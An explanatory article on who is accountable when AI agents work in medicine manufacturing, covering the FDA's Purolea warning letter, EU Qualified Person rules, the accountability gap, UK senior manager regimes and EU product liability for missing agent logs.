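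The European Commission's Annex 16 divides responsibility for a medicine. The company that holds the marketing authorisation has ultimate responsibility for the medicine's safety and quality over its lifetime, and the Qualified Person answers for each batch. Several Qualified Persons can share responsibility for a batch if they agree in writing who is responsible for what, including who assesses deviations. Each needs detailed knowledge of the steps they are responsible for, and should have ongoing assurance that their reliance on the plant's quality system is "well founded".

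If an AI tool checks the batch documents, a Qualified Person probably doesn't need to repeat the checks, but she does need to see the tool's test results, error trends and any version changes. She can also refuse to certify the batch, so she has control over it even if she has none over the model.

The role of Qualified Person will survive the reform of EU medicines law, which received final approval on 25 November 2026, according to the European Parliament's *EU:n lääkealaa koskevat uudet säännöt* (2026). *EU Reaches Landmark on Reform of Pharmaceutical Legislation* notes that the conditions for qualifying have moved to an annex but are not much easier to meet.

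### The Purolea case

FDA investigators inspected Purolea Cosmetics Lab, a drug maker in Livonia, Michigan, that made homeopathic products, in October 2025. The agency issued its warning letter about AI agents, *Purolea Cosmetics Lab* (2026), to the company on 2 April 2026.

The firm had many problems besides its use of AI. The investigators found insects, filth and leaves in the building, and a loading door that exposed the production area to the outdoors. The firm also claimed that two of its products relieved shingles and genital herpes, though the FDA had approved neither.

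Purolea told the investigators that it used AI agents to help it comply with FDA regulations. The agents had created its drug specifications, procedures and master production records, which define what a product must contain and how staff must make it. The firm had not properly reviewed these documents. It had also sold its products without process validation, which means demonstrating that a manufacturing process reliably delivers the required quality. When the investigators pointed this out, the firm replied that it hadn't known about the requirement because its AI agent had never mentioned it.

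| What the firm did | Provision it breached |
|---|---|
| Used AI-written documents without adequate review | § 211.22(c): the quality unit must approve or reject procedures and specifications that affect the drug |
| Sold drugs without process validation | § 211.100: production and process controls |
| Released batches before anyone had reviewed their records | § 211.22(a): review by the quality unit |
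| Did not test each batch for harmful microbes | § 211.165(b): laboratory testing before release |
| Trusted suppliers' certificates without checking them | § 211.84(d): testing of ingredients |

These breaches made the drugs "adulterated" under section 501(a)(2)(B) of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. The section applies to any drug whose manufacture does not conform to GMP, even if nobody has found a fault in the drug itself.

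Purolea had already stopped making drugs when the letter arrived. If it starts again and uses AI for GMP work, an authorised person from its quality unit must review and clear any output or recommendation from an AI agent. The firm must also notify the FDA before it resumes production, and should have a qualified consultant audit the whole operation. In the meantime, it must explain how it will verify the products still on the market.

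The requirement to review AI output would have addressed the unreviewed specifications, but it might not have exposed the missing validation. An officer could read every document the agent wrote, find each one accurate, and still not notice that a requirement was missing unless she knew the rules independently of the agent.

### How deep the review must go

The FDA's drug centre, CDER, has since repeated the demand in stronger terms. According to the National Law Review, CDER's acting director, Michael Davis, said that an "expert" from the quality unit must review, clear and authorise any AI agent's output before anyone acts on it. He added that over-reliance on AI as a substitute for human judgement "will be treated as a violation". Requiring an expert fits the problem of the missing validation. But if taken literally, the demand for review before action would rule out an agent that files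 provisional deviation classes for an officer to confirm later, even if the batch stays in quarantine until she does.

Neither the letter nor Davis explains what the reviewer has to do. Suppose an agent writes a 40-page master production record. An officer could spend half an hour reading it for obvious mistakes, or three hours comparing every weight, limit and mixing time with the development reports. A process expert could spend two days working out the critical steps independently and comparing the results with the record. All three are reviews, but the half-hour reading would probably miss a mixing time that is plausible but wrong.

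The phrase "any output" is also unclear. If an agent runs 40 searches for each of 1,000 deviations a year and a person takes one minute to clear each search, clearing them all takes 667 hours a year. The FDA presumably means outputs that the plant uses in a decision. But then no one would have to clear the searches, where an agent can miss the one old case that matters.

Lawyers at the firm Epstein Becker Green, writing in The National Law Review, consider a "reasonable basis" standard, which would require less review of an AI tool as its validated reliability grows. The 1978 rule on automated equipment already allows something similar for checks on computers. Without clear guidance, a quality officer has little reason to review less, because the time saved benefits the plant but she risks being blamed if something goes wrong. The lawyers think the FDA might eventually offer a voluntary programme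 in which it assesses AI tools itself. Plants would then not each have to validate the same tool from scratch, but each would still have to show that the tool worked on its own products.

### Ordinary enforcement or a new demand

James Boiani, also of Epstein Becker Green, told BioSpace that he considers the letter "a traditional action where AI is heavily involved". In his view, the FDA objected to a lack of oversight by the quality unit, as it has many times before. The cause was unusual, since the firm had replaced people with software.

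This view has good support. Every provision in the table is older than generative AI, and DLA Piper's *FDA warning letter highlights risks of using AI in drug manufacturing* (2026) stresses that the GMP requirements are not new. RAPS's *FDA warns drugmakers in India, China and the US for GMP issues* reports that the FDA told another drug maker, whose violations had recurred since a warning in 2023, that its quality unit could not fully exercise its authority. An attorney quoted in Eglovitch's *FDA warns firm for inappropriate use of AI in drug manufacturing* (2026) said the warning over AI use doesn't mean the agency opposes AI.

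Boiani is right about the violations. Purolea would have breached the same provision if a consultant had written the specifications and nobody had reviewed them. But the remedy goes further than the old rules. § 211.22(c) covers procedures and specifications that affect the drug, and it doesn't require the quality unit to clear every recommendation from a human consultant. Unlike a regulation, the warning letter doesn't bind other firms, but they would be unwise to ignore it. Vernessa Pollard of DLA Piper told BioSpace that she expects more detailed FDA guidance on AI in manufacturing within one to two years.

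### The accountability gap

Purolea's excuse was weak because the firm could easily have looked up the rule. The case is harder when a firm tests its agent, limits its permissions and reviews its outputs, but still sells a contaminated batch because the agent did something nobody foresaw.

Chris Reed and colleagues argue in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* that such cases undermine the usual reason for holding people responsible. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

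1. Regulation makes people responsible on the assumption that they can predict the risks of their activity and control them.
2. They need knowledge and control at the same time. It is hard to blame someone who knew of a risk but couldn't act, or who could have acted but had no way of knowing.
3. An agent chooses its own means, so its user may be unable to foresee what it will do or to find out afterwards why it did it.
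4. When the agent causes harm, there may be nobody who had both knowledge and control. This is the "accountability gap".

They conclude that regulators can still hold firms responsible for what their AI does, but will find it increasingly hard to justify this on the grounds that people at the firm could have foreseen and prevented it.

The obvious answer is the firm, because it chose the tool. European data protection authorities have taken this position. The Dutch tax authority used an automated scoring system that marked thousands of benefit applicants from certain minorities as suspected fraudsters. The tax authority argued that no human had decided to discriminate and that the cause was a poorly understood model. The Dutch data protection authority rejected this argument on the grounds that an organisation that deploys such a system and uses its output is responsible for the result.

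Reed and colleagues object that the law doesn't hold people responsible for every failure of a machine or a human agent, because responsibility depends on which risks were foreseeable and what precautions they took. That is true of negligence law, but drug law is stricter. A US drug is adulterated if its manufacture breaches GMP, whatever the firm knew. In *United States v. Park* (1975), the Supreme Court upheld the conviction of a supermarket chain's president over rats in a food warehouse, although he had delegated sanitation to others. He was liable because he had the authority to prevent or correct the violation and failed to do so. An officer can still defend himself by showing that he was powerless to do either. For the firm and its senior officers, the gap in responsibility is much narrower in medicine manufacture than the general argument suggests.

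Strict liability determines who pays or faces punishment, but the firm still needs to know what went wrong to prevent a repeat. Reed and colleagues also warn that regulation can reward ignorance, because a firm that monitors its AI closely produces evidence that it knew of a fault. GMP partly counteracts this, since failing to investigate a discrepancy is itself a violation, but a plant could still decide not to log its agent's searches.

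Deciding when an AI has fallen short is also difficult. Reed and colleagues suggest requiring it to perform at least as well as a person would in the same situation, much as the UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 compares self-driving cars with careful and competent drivers. Quality experts could apply this test to the class an AI assigns to a deviation. The test is harder to apply if an agent makes half as many errors as the staff but occasionally makes one that no trained person would, because the agent meets the standard on average but clearly fails it in that case.

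### When a reviewer absorbs the blame

The gap is wider for individuals, and firms may fill it by blaming whoever signed last. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish describes this in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the passengers. Elish argues that a person in an automated system can similarly absorb the moral and legal blame for a failure they had little control over, protecting the system and its makers. One of her cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. Early accounts blamed the operators, but their control panel had misled them about whether a crucial valve was closed.

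A crash in Arizona in 2018 also fits her description. An Uber test car driving itself killed a woman pushing a bicycle across the road after its software repeatedly failed to classify her correctly. The safety driver had been watching a video on her phone. Prosecutors charged the driver, who later pleaded guilty to endangerment, but found no basis for criminal charges against Uber. The driver was clearly at fault, but federal investigators also criticised Uber for supervising its drivers poorly and doing too little about the complacency that automation causes.

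Record-keeping rules could produce the same pattern in a medicine plant. Suppose an officer approves a deviation's classification as "minor" because the agent's search missed a similar deviation from last year. The rules require the plant to keep her signature but not a record of the search. If the batch harms patients, an investigator will find her name on the wrong classification but no record of why she approved it.

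Before blaming a reviewer, a firm should establish what she could have done. Reed and colleagues consider oversight meaningful only if reviewers can see what the system is doing and have the expertise, authority and practical capacity to act. An officer with 100 approvals a day has under five minutes for each. If she also needs her manager's permission to reject a classification, she lacks both the capacity and the authority to act, and the managers who designed her job should answer for the result.

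Elish's argument doesn't excuse a reviewer who had the evidence and the time to check it but didn't. Reviewers who faced no consequences would have less reason to be careful. The Qualified Person is a poor example of a crumple zone in one respect, because she can stop a batch by withholding her signature. This protects her only if the firm accepts the delay and doesn't pressure her to sign.

### Senior managers in UK finance

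UK financial regulation tries to place responsibility with senior managers. Its Senior Managers and Certification Regime, which began with banks in 2016, requires each senior manager to have a written statement of responsibilities, so that the regulator knows in advance who answers for which part of the firm. If the firm breaks a rule, the regulator can act against the manager in charge of that area, but it has to show that the manager didn't take the steps reasonably expected of someone in that position. The person held responsible is therefore someone who can pay for more testing or switch a tool off.

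The TSB case shows how the regime works when a supplier fails. In 2018 the bank moved its customers to a new IT system, and many lost access to their accounts. Regulators fined TSB £48.65 million. In 2023 they also fined its former chief information officer £81,620 because he had not made sure that the bank obtained enough assurance about the main supplier's readiness. He should have asked for better evidence before relying on the supplier, though he didn't have to understand every line of code.

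An AI agent makes "reasonable steps" harder to define, since nobody yet knows which tests and limits a careful manager would insist on. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), one of the UK's financial regulators, examined the issue in its 2026 Mills Review of AI in retail finance. Reed and colleagues report that the review recognises the regulator may be unable to identify who was responsible for an AI-mediated decision. The FCA had earlier suggested that it was unlikely to accept an AI's autonomy as a defence, but the review leaves that question to future reform of liability rules. It also recommends that the FCA use AI agents to supervise firms, partly because a change in a shared model could affect many firms at once without any of them seeing the pattern.

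Medicine plants have no equivalent regime for their AI tools, but they could copy the main idea by naming an owner for each tool. The owner should have the budget to test the tool and the authority to stop it.

### Suppliers who know more than the plant

The plant usually buys its agent from a vendor that builds it on another company's model. Suppose the model's developer knows that a new version handles long documents less well, but the vendor doesn't know this and adopts it. The plant then gives the agent 200-page batch files. Each company made a reasonable choice given what it knew, but together they created a system that misses discrepancies.

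Reed and colleagues would keep the regulated firm mainly responsible but extend regulation to suppliers, according to their contribution, knowledge and ability to prevent harm. UK financial regulation already covers suppliers in two ways. Under FCA rules, firms must ensure that their outsourcing suppliers disclose developments that could seriously affect the service, cooperate with the regulator and give access to data and premises. The Treasury can also designate a supplier as a "critical third party" if its failure could threaten financial stability. The supplier must then carry out self-assessments and incident exercises. That power is designed for failures that affect the whole financial system, so it would do little about an agent that makes occasional mistakes at one bank.

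In US drug manufacturing, responsibility stays with the manufacturer. The FDA regards contractors as extensions of the manufacturer, and it told Purolea that the company was responsible for its drugs' quality regardless of its agreements with a contract facility. A manufacturer should therefore negotiate for advance notice of model changes, the vendor's known failure cases, and logs it can keep itself. It may not get all of this, because vendors treat much of it as confidential. The National Law Review notes that a manufacturer may be able to sue for its losses if a vendor has overstated what its tool can do.

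### The EU's new product liability rules

None of these rules compensates an injured patient. In the EU she can claim under the revised Product Liability Directive, (EU) 2024/2853, which covers products that companies place on the market after 9 December 2026. A 1985 directive still governs earlier products. Liability doesn't depend on fault, but the patient has to prove that the product was defective, that she suffered damage, and that the defect caused it.

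The new directive explicitly treats software, including AI, as a product. A patient who receives a wrong result from diagnostic software can therefore claim against the software's maker. A patient harmed by a contaminated injection would normally claim against the medicine's maker, because the medicine is defective regardless of how the plant classified its deviations. She might also try to sue the vendor of the deviation agent, but a court might not accept that the agent's misclassification caused her injury. The plant can't use the directive to recover its own losses, because only natural persons can claim under it.

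Two articles make records especially important. Under Article 9, a patient who presents enough facts and evidence to make her claim plausible can ask the court to order the company to disclose relevant evidence at its disposal. The court must limit disclosure to what is necessary and proportionate, and it can protect trade secrets. The company may have to present the evidence in a form she can understand.

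Article 10 then shifts part of the burden of proof. The court must presume that the product was defective if:

- the company fails to disclose the evidence;
- the product breaches a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent that kind of damage;
- the damage resulted from an obvious malfunction in normal use.

The directive's recitals apply the rule on safety requirements to products that lack legally required means of logging their operation. This could affect AI medical devices once the AI Act's logging duties apply to them in August 2028. The court can also presume that a product was defective, or that the defect caused the damage, if the patient shows that this is likely but technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove. The company can rebut any of these presumptions.

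### How a missing record changes who pays

A presumption decides the case when the evidence is evenly balanced. Suppose a judge can't tell whether a vial was contaminated. The patient loses if she has to prove that it was, but the company loses if the court presumes that it was.

Suppose a patient develops a serious infection after an injection and claims €300,000. The filling room lost pressure while the plant was making her batch, and the AI agent classified the deviation as "minor". The agent's vendor has capped its liability at €50,000 by contract. The outcome of the claim could depend on the agent's log and the data stored with it.

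| The log | What follows in court | Who probably bears the loss |
|---|---|---|
| The plant produces it, and it shows that the pressure fell after staff had sealed the last vial | The deviation no longer supports the patient's claim | The patient |
| The plant produces it, and it shows that a faulty update by the vendor hid an earlier contamination | It helps the patient to prove her case | The plant €250,000, the vendor €50,000 |
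| The plant has it but withholds it | The court presumes that the medicine was defective | The plant, unless it can rebut the presumption |
| The vendor deleted it, and the plant kept no copy | The plant can't use it to rebut the claim or to show that the vendor was at fault | The plant, if the patient's other evidence is good enough |

The last row is the least certain. The duty to disclose covers only evidence at the company's disposal, so a log that no longer exists may not trigger the presumption. The patient could argue instead that the plant broke mandatory rules on manufacturing records. This argument would be strong if the deviation report itself were missing, but weaker if only the log of the agent's searches were missing, because EU manufacturing rules don't expressly require a plant to keep one. Even if she establishes the defect, she must still show that it caused her infection.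 The court will presume that it did if the infection is of a kind that typically results from such a defect.

US federal courts treat accidental losses of electronic records more leniently than deliberate ones. If a company loses records that it should have preserved for a lawsuit because it failed to take reasonable steps to keep them, the court can order measures to offset the disadvantage to the other side. But the court can presume that the lost records were unfavourable only if the company intended to deprive the other side of them.

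Plants also need to consider whether to keep records longer than the EU guide requires. A patient has three years to sue from when she knew, or should have known, about the damage, the defect and who was responsible. The right to compensation generally ends ten years after the product went on the market, or after 25 years if the injury was slow to appear. If the Qualified Person certifies a batch with a two-year shelf life in January 2027, the plant can destroy the batch's file in January 2032 under the EU guide. It could still face a claim in 2036, when it would no longer have the records to show that the deviation was harmless.
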